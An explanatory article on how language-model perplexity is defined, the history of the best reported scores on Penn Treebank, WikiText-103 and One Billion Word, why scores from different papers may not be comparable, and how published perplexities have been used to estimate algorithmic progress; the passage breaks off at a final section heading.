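# The fall in language-model perplexity on Penn Treebank, WikiText-103 and One Billion Word

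## Perplexity and the best reported scores on the three benchmarks

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Most language models predict each token (a word, part of a word or a single character) from the tokens before it. Speech recognisers and translation systems have long used such predictions to choose between candidate sentences, and today's chatbots are language models trained on far more text. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

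For about a decade, researchers compared their models on a few shared test texts, among them Penn Treebank, WikiText-103 and One Billion Word. On Penn Treebank, the best reported perplexity fell from about 141, for a model that counts short word sequences, to 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Scores on the other two benchmarks also fell severalfold. The fall came partly from bigger computers and more training text and partly from better methods, and researchers have since used the published scores to estimate how much the better methods contributed.

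### From probabilities to perplexity

Take a test text of n tokens, and let p(wᵢ) be the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ))

The expression inside the brackets is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens that came next, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Training a language model normally minimizes this loss on the training text, so perplexity is the exponential of the training objective, computed on held-out text. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, measures the loss in bits and raises two to the power of the average, which gives the same perplexity.

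If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words in a text, its average loss is 1.386 nats and its perplexity is 4. On average, it did as well as if it had faced four equally likely choices at every word. If the last probability were 1/8,000 instead of 1/8, the perplexity would rise to 40, because the logarithmic loss is large when a model gives the actual word a very low probability. A model that assigned equal probability to every word in a 10,000-word vocabulary would have a perplexity of 10,000.

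Percentage falls in perplexity look much bigger than the matching falls in loss. Going from 141 to 20.5 cuts perplexity by 85%, but the loss only drops from 4.95 to 3.02 nats, or 39%. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reported that a combination of models lowered perplexity by 35% and cross-entropy by 10%. Point differences are misleading too, since a drop from 141 to 131 lowers the loss by 0.07 nats, while a drop from 30.5 to 20.5 lowers it by 0.40. Ratios are safer because halving perplexity always lowers the loss by 0.69 nats.

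### The models

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. A 5-gram model uses counts of which words followed the previous four in the training text. Most possible sequences never occur there, so the model needs a smoothing rule that reserves some probability for them. Kneser-Ney smoothing became the standard rule.

Recurrent neural networks process text in order and carry a summary of it forward, but in plain recurrent networks that summary fades quickly. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds memory cells with gates that control what the network stores, overwrites and passes on. The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to relate all positions in a stretch of text to one another, rather than processing the words one at a time. Because it suits parallel hardware, it made very large models practical.

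### The test texts

| Benchmark | Source | Training tokens | Test tokens | Vocabulary | Tokens outside the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Wall Street Journal | 929,590 | 82,431 | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia articles | 103,227,021 | 245,569 | 267,735 | 0.4% |
| One Billion Word | News sentences | 829,250,940 | 159,658 | 793,471 | 0.28% |

In 2010, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues prepared the version of Penn Treebank that language modellers use. They put every word in lower case, removed punctuation, replaced numbers with the letter N, and replaced every word outside the 10,000 most frequent with a single "unknown" token, which left the text quite different from real English. In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), Merity, Xiong and colleagues objected in particular to the loss of rare words, including names, because they are hard to predict and predicting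 them often matters most.

Their replacement, WikiText-103, has 28,475 training articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". It keeps capitals, numbers and punctuation. It also keeps each article whole, at an average of about 3,600 tokens, so a model can use information from many paragraphs earlier. A smaller version, WikiText-2, has about two million training tokens and a smaller vocabulary, but the same 60 test articles.

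Chelba and colleagues built One Billion Word from about 2.9 billion words of news text. They removed duplicate sentences, which left about 0.8 billion words, and shuffled the remaining sentences. They noted that the random order makes the benchmark useless for testing memory across sentences. The average sentence has only about 20 words.

### Penn Treebank

The early scores are known mostly from later papers. Merity and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig for scores of 141.2 with a Kneser-Ney 5-gram and 124.7 with a recurrent network, and Graves quotes nearly the same figures from Mikolov's doctoral thesis. Combining models helped a great deal even then. A recurrent network with topic information scored 92.0 when combined with the 5-gram and a cache (a store of recent words that raises their predicted probability).

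Penn Treebank has under a million training words, so a large network overfits. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, found that their best LSTM without regularisation had only 200 units per layer and reached a perplexity of 114.5. Dropout, which zeroes random parts of a network during training, reduces overfitting, but in recurrent networks the noise damaged the memory as it passed from word to word. They therefore applied dropout only to the connections between layers. This let them train a network with 1,500 units per layer, which lowered perplexity to 78.4. Averaging the predictions of 38 such networks gave 68.7.

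Perplexity fell in smaller steps over the next five years, with many of the gains coming from models of about 24 million parameters. The AWD-LSTM in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) applied dropout to the recurrent weights of an otherwise ordinary LSTM and reached 57.3. A standard model turns its internal state into word probabilities through one function, the softmax. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) argues that this limits how varied the predictions can be, and its model reached 54.44 by mixing 15 softmaxes. Dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps learning from test text it has already predicted, lowered the score to 47.69.

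*Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2019) let the incoming word and the network's previous output rescale each other several times before the LSTM processed them. It reached a perplexity of 50.1, or 44.8 with dynamic evaluation. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (Melis, 2022) rewired the LSTM cell and changed the training objective, lowering these scores to 47.9 and 42.9.

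| Year | Model | Test perplexity | Extra training data or test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 141.2 | No |
| 2012 | Recurrent network | 124.7 | No |
| 2012 | Recurrent network with topics, 5-gram and cache | 92.0 | Cache |
| 2014 | LSTM with dropout | 78.4 | No |
| 2014 | Average of 38 LSTMs with dropout | 68.7 | No |
| 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | No |
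| 2016 | Recurrent cell found by automated search | 62.4 | No |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | No |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM with cache | 52.8 | Cache |
| 2017 | Mixture of softmaxes | 54.44 | No |
| 2017 | Mixture of softmaxes | 47.69 | Dynamic evaluation |
| 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | 35.76 | Extra data |
| 2019 | BERT-Large-CAS | 31.3 | Extra data |
| 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | 50.1 | No |
| 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | 44.8 | Dynamic evaluation |
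| 2020 | GPT-3, zero-shot | 20.50 | Extra data |
| 2022 | Mogrifier with rewired LSTM | 47.9 | No |
| 2022 | Mogrifier with rewired LSTM | 42.9 | Dynamic evaluation |

Transformers trained only on Penn Treebank never set the record on that benchmark. Transformer-XL, which carries over information from earlier text, scored 54.5 with 24 million parameters, about the same as the plain LSTM that Melis and colleagues had tuned as a baseline. The big drops came from models trained on other text. OpenAI tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero-shot, meaning without training them on the benchmark's training set.

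*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes a perplexity of 20.50 as a new record by 15 points, which is about the gap from GPT-2's 35.76. But OpenCodePapers, a copy of the Papers with Code leaderboards, also lists 31.3 from April 2019 for BERT-Large-CAS, a model built on Google's pretrained BERT. The margin over that score is about 11 points.

### WikiText-103

The WikiText-103 record starts with a neural network, an LSTM. In *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016) reported a perplexity of 48.7 for the LSTM and 40.8 after adding a cache of the last 2,000 words. They added the cache because a word can be much more common in one document than in the whole collection. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the Wikipedia article on tigers and 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole.

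The same paper also shows the effect of training data alone. On WikiText-2, which has the same test articles, the paper's LSTM had a perplexity of 99.3. Training on about fifty times as much text halved the perplexity, even though the larger vocabulary gave the model more words to choose between.

*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) replaced recurrence with stacked convolutions, which compute each prediction from a fixed window of preceding words. Its 14-layer network reached a perplexity of 37.2. LSTMs with added memory reached 29.2 in 2018, according to NLP-progress's community list of results, *Language modeling*.

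The score fell by more than ten points in one step when transformers arrived. Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli's adaptive-input transformer, which gives frequent words larger internal representations than rare ones, has a published score of 18.7. NLP-progress lists 20.5, probably from an early draft, since its One Billion Word figure for the same work is also higher than the one on OpenCodePapers.

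| Year | Model | Test perplexity | Extra training data or test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | LSTM | 48.7 | No |
| 2016 | LSTM with 2,000-word cache | 40.8 | Cache |
| 2016 | Gated convolutional network | 37.2 | No |
| 2018 | LSTM with added memory | 29.2 | Cache and other adaptation |
| 2018 | Transformer with adaptive inputs | 18.7 | No |
| 2019 | Transformer-XL | 18.3 | No |
| 2019 | Transformer-XL | 16.4 | Dynamic evaluation |
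| 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | 17.48 | Extra data |
| 2019 | Megatron-LM, zero-shot | 10.81 | Extra data |
| 2019 | kNN-LM | 15.79 | Cache |
| 2020 | Routing Transformer | 15.8 | Unclear |

Three of the 2019 entries achieved low scores in quite different ways. GPT-2 was trained on millions of web pages. kNN-LM used only the benchmark's own text, but at test time it searched the training set for contexts similar to the current one and raised the probability of the words that had followed them. Megatron-LM relied mainly on scale. NVIDIA trained the 8.3-billion-parameter transformer on a corpus far larger than WikiText-103.

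The Routing Transformer, which limits attention to groups of related positions, scored 15.8, but it is unclear whether that score used dynamic evaluation. NLP-progress marks it with an asterisk for dynamic evaluation. However, it also marks the Compressive Transformer's 17.1 that way, and then lists a separate 16.1 for that model "with basic dynamic evaluation", so the asterisk is weak evidence that the 15.8 used it.

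### One Billion Word

Chelba and colleagues introduced the One Billion Word benchmark with a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model at a perplexity of 67.6 and a recurrent network with n-gram features at 51.3. Mixing all their models gave 43.8. Counting longer word sequences helped n-gram models only a little. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reports that going from five-word to eight-word sequences lowered Kneser-Ney's perplexity from 67.6 to 62.9, with only 0.3 of the drop coming from the step from seven words to eight. With Katz smoothing, an older method, longer sequences raised perplexity.

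In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) achieved the largest single drop in perplexity on One Billion Word. Overfitting is less of a concern on a corpus this large, and they found that bigger LSTMs kept doing better. Their best single model, which built its word representations from characters, reached 30.0. Averaging ten LSTMs with a skip-gram model, which counts word sequences with gaps in them, gave 23.7. The best models took three weeks to train on 32 GPUs. Dauphin and colleagues came close to the single-model score, reaching 31.9 after two weeks on eight GPUs of a different type.

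Mixture-of-experts models followed in 2017. They contain many subnetworks and send each token through only a few, so the parameter count can grow much faster than the computation per token. The larger of the 2017 models had five billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 28.0. That figure and the later ones come from OpenCodePapers.

| Year | Model | Test perplexity | Extra training data or test-time adaptation |
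|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 67.6 | No |
| 2013 | Recurrent network with n-gram features | 51.3 | No |
| 2013 | Combination of models | 43.8 | No |
| 2014 | Kneser-Ney 8-gram | 62.9 | No |
| 2016 | LSTM with character inputs | 30.0 | No |
| 2016 | Ten LSTMs and a skip-gram model | 23.7 | No |
| 2016 | Gated convolutional network | 31.9 | No |
| 2017 | Mixture of experts | 28.0 | No |
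| 2018 | Transformer with adaptive inputs | 23.02 | No |
| 2019 | Transformer-XL | 21.8 | No |
| 2019 | GPT-2, zero-shot | 42.16 | Extra data |
| 2021 | OmniNet | 21.5 | No |
| 2024 | Transformer baseline in a diffusion paper | 20.09 | Unclear |

The scores reported here exclude a perplexity of 23.3 that Dauphin and colleagues' comparison lists for a modified LSTM by Oleksii Kuchaiev and Boris Ginsburg. That score would have made it easily the best single model of early 2017. However, OpenCodePapers lists 36.0 for the same work and NLP-progress lists nothing from it below 35.1, so 23.3 looks like a mistake or a figure since withdrawn.

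GPT-2's perplexity of 42.16 on One Billion Word is unusually high, roughly twice Transformer-XL's from the same winter. OpenAI attributed this to the size of the benchmark's own training set and to the shuffling of sentences, which removes all long-range structure. Both explanations are plausible, because GPT-2 was trained on whole web pages and tested on isolated sentences with almost no context, while its competitors had trained on some 800 million words of such sentences.

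Results on the other two benchmarks support the first explanation, because outside text helped more on the one with less training text. On Penn Treebank, which has under a million training words, GPT-2's perplexity was more than ten points lower than that of any model trained on the benchmark alone. On WikiText-103, which has a hundred million, it was less than a point lower than Transformer-XL's.

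### Where the records stopped

GPT-3 has held the overall Penn Treebank record, a perplexity of 20.50, since May 2020. Among models that use only the benchmark's training text, Melis set the most recent record in November 2022. The latest WikiText-103 entries in NLP-progress are from 2020, and Megatron-LM's perplexity of 10.81 is older than those.

The best reported perplexity on One Billion Word has fallen little since Transformer-XL in January 2019. OmniNet, a transformer variant, lowered it by 0.3 points in 2021. The 20.09 reported in 2024 came from a model with 110 million parameters, about a seventh of Transformer-XL's size. Because the model is so small, some of the gain may come from preparing the text differently.

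Large models kept improving at prediction after 2020, but the three benchmarks were no longer good tests of them. OpenAI did not report GPT-3's scores on One Billion Word or the Wikipedia benchmarks because much or all of their text was already in its training data. It still reported a Penn Treebank score because that corpus predates the modern internet. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) showed that scores on One Billion Word, whose news dates from 2011 or earlier, get worse as the training text becomes more recent.

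The test sets still have some narrower uses. Researchers who compress trained models, by storing the weights at lower precision or deleting some of them, commonly report perplexity on the WikiText-2 test articles before and after as a quick check for damage. One Billion Word is used in research on diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words over several passes instead of predicting from left to right. The 20.09 comes from one such paper, where it is the conventional baseline's score, and the diffusion model scored 23.00.

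## Why scores from different papers may not be comparable

The record scores come from dozens of papers, and the people who listed them copied the numbers without rerunning the models. Neighbouring entries can therefore differ in how researchers divided the text, how much context each model had, what it had trained on, and whether it kept learning during the test. Some of these differences change perplexity by 30% or more, which is more than most record-setting gains.

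### Who kept the records

During 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, kept a list of results from across AI, including Penn Treebank perplexity. The list was a notebook, now an archive, called *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017). Eckersley and Nasser entered some of the language data by hand and merged in the rest from existing collections. They asked contributors to record which version of a paper first reported a score, but admitted that they had not checked this carefully for roughly their first 100 entries.

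A model's reported perplexity may change between drafts of the same paper. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) gives a WikiText-103 perplexity of 17.6, but NLP-progress lists 17.1 for the same model, probably from a different draft.

Papers with Code became a much more widely used record. It launched in 2018 and joined Facebook AI in 2019, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). Authors and third parties could both submit results. The site flagged models that had used extra training data, so readers could tell GPT-3 apart from a model trained on Penn Treebank alone. It had no flag for dynamic evaluation, which readers could identify only from the names of entries.

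Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, and its address began redirecting to GitHub. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a contributor named Arnaud described looking for uploaded datasets that had disappeared without notice.

The scores themselves seem easier to recover than López-Moreno and colleagues suggest when they list historical benchmark tables among the information that is "not fully recoverable". Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has about 2,250 entries of evaluation tables and 300,000 links between papers and code, copied from the site's public files at the end of July. In May 2026 Niels Rogge, a Hugging Face engineer, launched a successor to the site at a new address. According to his post, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), it has about 3,000 results so far, starting with models that Hugging Face's own software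 supports, so old LSTM scores are unlikely to be a priority.

The forecasting site Metaculus also tried to track the Penn Treebank record. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, asked what the lowest word-level score would be by the end of 2024. The 18 forecasters predicted 19.9, slightly below GPT-3's 20.5. Metaculus lists the question as annulled on 1 January 2025, without giving a reason. The closure of Papers with Code probably was not the cause, since it came more than six months later.

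### Tokens and words

Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, so it depends on how the text is split into tokens. If a model splits "unbelievable" into three pieces, it makes three predictions instead of one. The total loss on the word may stay the same, but dividing it by three gives a lower average and therefore a lower perplexity.

The total loss on a text equals the number of units times the average loss per unit, whichever unit one uses. This gives

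tokens × ln PPL_token = words × ln PPL_word

and therefore

PPL_word = PPL_token^(tokens/words)

For example, a model with a perplexity of 12 per token, on text with 1.3 tokens per word, has a perplexity of 12^1.3, or about 25.3, per word. Someone who compared the 12 directly with a word-level model's 25.3 would think it far better, when the two predict the text equally well. (The formula is slightly harsh on subword models. They also give some probability to other ways of splitting the same word, which it ignores.)

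Measuring perplexity per token instead of per word can lower it substantially without any change in the predictions. At 1.1 tokens per word, a word-level perplexity of 60 becomes about 41 per token, a fall of 31%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, cite an experiment in which switching an LSTM to subwords lowered perplexity by about 30%. A drop that size could come from better handling of rare words, from the change of unit, or from both, so readers need to know whether researchers converted the score to word level. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports a converted, word-level perplexity of 10.81 on WikiText-103.

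Word-level scores also depend on the vocabulary. On Penn Treebank, a model gets full credit for predicting the "unknown" token without identifying the rare word it replaced. In *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2016) built a model that reads each word's spelling and could have used the missing words. They kept the standard text to allow an exact comparison with earlier work, and accepted that this put their model at a disadvantage.

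### How the text is prepared

WikiText puts spaces around punctuation and writes the hyphen in a compound word as "@-@". A model trained on WikiText learns these conventions, while one trained on ordinary web pages assigns them lower probability.

Before scoring GPT-2, OpenAI wrote rules to turn the benchmark text back into something closer to ordinary English. The rules are reversible, so the model's probability for the restored text can be used as its probability for the original. Ho and colleagues estimate that this improved perplexity on WikiText-103 by about 10%. The correction seems reasonable for a zero-shot model, since the artefacts it removes have little to do with predicting English. But it makes a comparison with another zero-shot model misleading if that model had to predict the unrestored text.

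### How much context the model sees

N-gram baselines usually treat each sentence as independent, while LSTMs normally carry their memory from one sentence to the next. In *N-gram Language Modeling Using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017) tested an LSTM both ways on Penn Treebank. Its perplexity was 84 when it kept its memory between sentences and 95, or 13% higher, when they reset it at the start of every sentence. The Kneser-Ney n-gram model in the same experiments had a perplexity of 143.

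Context therefore explains part of the LSTM's lead. The gap between perplexities of 143 and 84 is 0.53 nats of loss, and resetting the LSTM's memory removes 0.12 nats, a little under a quarter. The n-gram model would probably have gained little from crossing sentence boundaries, because it uses only the previous four words.

Transformers can usually process only a fixed number of tokens at once, called the window, so researchers have to cut a long test text into pieces. If the pieces don't overlap, the first token in each has no context and the next few have very little. To give these tokens more context, researchers can overlap the windows, moving forward by a set number of tokens, called the stride, and scoring only the new tokens each time. A shorter stride gives each scored token more context but takes more computation.

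The shortest possible stride is one token, which means every window after the first contributes a single prediction. *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning* (2024) uses this method on WikiText-103. With a window of 1,024 tokens, covering the benchmark's 245,569 test tokens would take about 240 windows without overlap and almost 245,000 with a stride of one. Running that many windows is practical for a small model but takes a great deal of compute for a large one, so researchers moved to longer strides when evaluating larger models. Longer strides can raise perplexity by around 10% at realistic settings, according to Ho and colleagues.

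### Learning during the test

A model with fixed weights can only exploit repetition within a document through its memory or its window. Dynamic evaluation also adjusts the weights during the test. In the version by Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, the procedure is:

1. Cut the test text into short segments, of five words each for word-level models.
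2. Predict the first segment with the trained weights and record the loss.
3. Take one small training step that would have lowered that loss.
4. Pull the weights slightly back towards their trained values, so that older text gradually loses its influence.
5. Predict the next segment with the new weights, and repeat.

In its simplest form, the update after segment sᵢ is

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η∇L(sᵢ) + λ(θ_g − θᵢ₋₁)

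where θ_g is the trained weights, η sets the size of the training step and λ sets the strength of the pull back. Krause and colleagues' best version also adjusts both terms separately for each weight, according to how large its gradients were on the training data.

A model that adapts during testing learns from the test set, but it is scored on each passage before learning from it. Graves argued that this is legitimate in prediction problems as long as the model makes only one pass through the test data. He also thought it gave a fairer comparison with compression programs, which have no separate training and test sets and adapt as they go.

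The gain from dynamic evaluation depends on the text. Krause and colleagues used it to lower the perplexity of their copy of the AWD-LSTM from 57.7 to 51.1 (11%) on Penn Treebank and from 66.1 to 44.3 (33%) on WikiText-2. They attribute the larger gain to patterns that recur across WikiText's unshuffled articles. The update rule alone can also make two scores labelled "dynamic evaluation" differ by 6%. With a simpler LSTM on Penn Treebank, the older form of dynamic evaluation lowered perplexity from 85.6 to 76.2, while their best version lowered it to 71.7.

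A cache achieves something similar without changing the weights. In the neural cache by Grave and colleagues, the model stores its internal state at each position along with the word that came next. When it has to predict a new word, it compares its current state with the stored ones, and words that followed similar states get more weight. The final probability is a mixture:

p(w) = (1 − λ) p_model(w) + λ p_cache(w)

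Suppose the model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.001, the cache gives it 0.05, and the cache's weight λ is 0.1. The mixture gives 0.0059, almost six times as much as the model alone. If the next word is "tiger", the loss falls by about 1.8 nats. On the Penn Treebank test set, the cache lowered the LSTM's perplexity from 82.3 to 72.1. On WikiText-2, a cache of 100 words lowered it from 99.3 to 81.6, and a cache of 2,000 words lowered it to 68.9.

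Researchers can add a cache or dynamic evaluation to almost any language model, so an old architecture with one of these methods may score better than a superior one without it. People who want to compare trained models therefore have a good reason to leave these scores out. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), a list of Penn Treebank results, excludes methods that use test-data statistics. NLP-progress ranks them with everything else and marks only some of them. FRAGE, a 2018 model, has a perplexity of 53.31 on the first list and 46.54 with dynamic evaluation on the second. Ho and colleagues leave cache and retrieval models out of their analysis because they expect these models to respond differently to changes in size and training data.

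Adapting to the test text is hard to separate from remembering it, though. A transformer with a long window can look back at earlier uses of a word, much as a cache does. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019), dynamic evaluation lowered Transformer-XL's WikiText-103 perplexity from 18.1 to 16.4. That is a 9% reduction, compared with 33% for the AWD-LSTM on the same test articles. Transformer-XL's longer memory may explain the smaller reduction, but it had also trained on about fifty times as much Wikipedia text, which left it less to learn during the test.

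### What the model trained on

A model trained on a benchmark's own training set learns the benchmark's subject matter, style and formatting, while a zero-shot model has usually trained on far more text. GPT-2's scores suggest that the more useful advantage varies by benchmark.

"Zero-shot" also covers very different training sets. Ho and colleagues cite a test from the paper that introduced the Pile, a large public training corpus. Researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models modelled on GPT-3, keeping the amount of training text fixed. Including Wikipedia and other curated text lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, or 32%. The architecture had not improved at all. (Both scores are well below the 10.81 of Megatron-LM, a model more than six times as large, so they are probably per subword token and comparable only with each other.)

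A model can legitimately train on Wikipedia if the WikiText-103 test articles are excluded. The Compressive Transformer paper raised the concern that models using huge corpora may have been trained on those articles, and compared its own score only with those of models trained on WikiText-103. For *Megatron-LM*, NVIDIA's researchers removed the test articles from their Wikipedia data and found that at most 10.8% of the test set's eight-word sequences still appeared anywhere in the training text.

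According to the GPT-2 paper, 9.09% of the eight-word sequences in WikiText-103's test set also appear in its own training set. Some overlap is normal because articles share stock phrases. The overlap with Megatron-LM's training data is only slightly higher, so that data is unlikely to contain many whole test articles, although a count of exact matches would miss close paraphrases.

Test text was less likely to have leaked into GPT-2's training data, which did not include Wikipedia. For GPT-3, the risk of leakage was serious enough that OpenAI withheld the Wikipedia scores. Leaked text could distort the scores of retrieval models even more. An ordinary model benefits from a leaked passage only if it has memorised it, while a retrieval model can look the passage up during the test and copy the next word.

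### Noise and drift

These differences bias a trend if they become more or less common over time. Otherwise, they only scatter the scores around the trend, which makes it harder to measure. Some noise is unavoidable even when researchers try to repeat the same test. The AWD-LSTM scored 57.3 in its original paper and 57.7 in Krause and colleagues' copy. Transformer-XL's published score was 18.3, but other researchers got 18.1 when they reran it.

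In an appendix to their study, Ho and colleagues sort the main sources of variation by their likely effect. The table below combines their judgments with the measurements above.

| Difference | Measured or estimated size | Likely effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Subwords instead of words | About 30% lower in one LSTM | One-time drop from around GPT onwards, which exaggerates progress |
| Wikipedia and curated text in training | 32% lower in the Pile test | Makes early web-trained models look worse and later gains larger |
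| Restoring ordinary text | About 10% lower | Mostly noise |
| Dynamic evaluation | 9% to 42% lower | Mostly noise, unless its use changed over time |
| Longer stride | About 10% higher | Mostly noise, but may hide some progress |
| Longer context | 10% to 60% as large as the yearly gain in loss from better algorithms | Lowers later scores |

The authors' explanation for the differences in stride suggests a trend over time, although they treat the differences as noise. If researchers used longer strides because models were getting bigger, later scores are slightly too high and understate the improvement, whereas the other effects exaggerate it.

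Gains from longer context are harder to classify as either real progress or a difference to correct for. A comparison of how well models use a given amount of context should correct for them. But models can handle longer contexts partly because researchers invented better methods, and in that sense the gains are real progress. The estimate in the table is a rough calculation from two studies of how loss falls as context grows. Ho and colleagues test statistically how far any of this changes the estimated rate of progress.

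### Current remedies

The simplest fix for the problem of units is to report bits per byte. This divides the total loss, in bits, by the number of bytes in the original text:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The number of bytes doesn't depend on how a model splits the text, so word, subword and character models all have the same denominator. In plain English text, one character is normally one byte. In 2013, Graves used bits per character to compare two LSTMs on Penn Treebank, one predicting words and the other characters. With about 5.6 characters per word, word-level perplexity is roughly 2^(5.6 × bits per character). The 5-gram's perplexity of 141 is about 1.28 bits per character, and a perplexity of 20.5 is about 0.78.

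Scores in bits per character can also be roughly compared with human performance. Eckersley and Nasser quote Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that people predict English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. But Penn Treebank's text is simplified, so a score in that range on it doesn't show that a model predicts as well as a person.

Changing the unit does not remove differences in context, adaptation or training data. Researchers can remove the first two by running every model through the same evaluation software, with the same text, window and stride. Ho and colleagues did this for 25 of the models in their dataset, using a public evaluation framework, but took the rest of their scores from around 200 papers.

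Collecting results automatically doesn't remove the need for such reruns. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that extracts scores from papers, requires them to use the same metric, and checks for outliers. The system can still merge results from different evaluation protocols, and according to the paper, judging compatibility is hard even for people. Rerunning a model requires its weights or enough detail to retrain it, and for many older LSTMs only the published score may remain.

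## Estimating algorithmic progress from published perplexities

A record perplexity can come from better methods, a bigger model, more training text or all three. Ho and colleagues tried to separate these causes by estimating how much less training compute newer models needed to reach the same score. They call this reduction algorithmic progress. It increases effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If methods become twice as efficient, a lab's existing computers can do what previously took twice as many.

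### The data

The study covers Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, but not One Billion Word. The researchers gathered more than 400 models, including the 25 they had evaluated themselves. Their method needs each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size, and about 231 models had all four. Including several near-copies of one model would make the estimates look more certain than they are, so the researchers kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

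The estimate excludes cache and retrieval models, compressed models, models trained to imitate larger ones, and models designed by automated search. It therefore omits some well-known models, including kNN-LM.

### The statistical model

The starting point is a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. A larger exponent makes its term shrink faster as N or D grows.

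Ho and colleagues then assume that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow exponentially with the calendar year, Y:

N_eff = N × exp[(α_year/α_param)(Y − Y₀)]

D_eff = D × exp[(β_year/β_data)(Y − Y₀)]

Y₀ is a reference year, and α_param and β_data are the two exponents from the scaling law. Putting the effective quantities into the law gives

L = E + (A/N^α_param) e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

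If a 2020 model and a 2016 model have the same N and D, the equation predicts a lower loss for the 2020 model and attributes the whole difference to methods.

The researchers compared about 90 versions of this equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each benchmark but shares the exponents and yearly rates. It also sets E to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses.

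### From the fit to a doubling time

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The doubling times are

T_N = (α_param/α_year) ln 2

T_D = (β_data/β_year) ln 2

T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

The preprint of March 2024 estimates α_param at 0.068, α_year at 0.004, β_data at 0.040 and β_year at 0.036. These values imply that effective parameters double every 11.8 years and effective data every 9.2 months, for a combined doubling time of 8.7 months. The paper's headline figure is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. It differs slightly because it is the median from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data.

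The exponents are small, so doubling the training data lowers the data term by only 2.7%. A year of progress lowers it by 3.5%, which is equivalent to about 1.3 doublings of data. Because both percentages are small, a modest error in either changes the doubling time a lot.

Neither yearly term is statistically significant alone, so the estimates are weak evidence that nearly all the progress was in using data better. The 95% interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and from −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year. When one is high in a resample, the other tends to be low, so the data constrain their combined effect much better than the split between them. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, later wrote in a newsletter of Epoch AI, the research group where most of the team worked, that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters.

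In the version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS later in 2024, the preferred model's median doubling time is 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3, and the median across the different forms of the equation is 7.5 months. (A chart in the paper swaps the two medians.) In this fit α_year is −0.001, which taken literally means that methods became slightly worse at using parameters. Doubling every 8.4 months multiplies effective compute by 2.7 a year, and doubling every 6.1 months multiplies it by 3.9.

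The paper also reports a cruder estimate that doesn't use the scaling law. The researchers picked a level of performance and measured how quickly the compute used by later models that matched it fell. It halved every 11.7 months at the level of Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months at the level of ALiBi, a later transformer. Both halving times are longer than the upper end of the preferred model's interval. Each is based on only a handful of models, but they give some reason to doubt a halving time as short as 6.1 months.

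### The 22,000-fold gain

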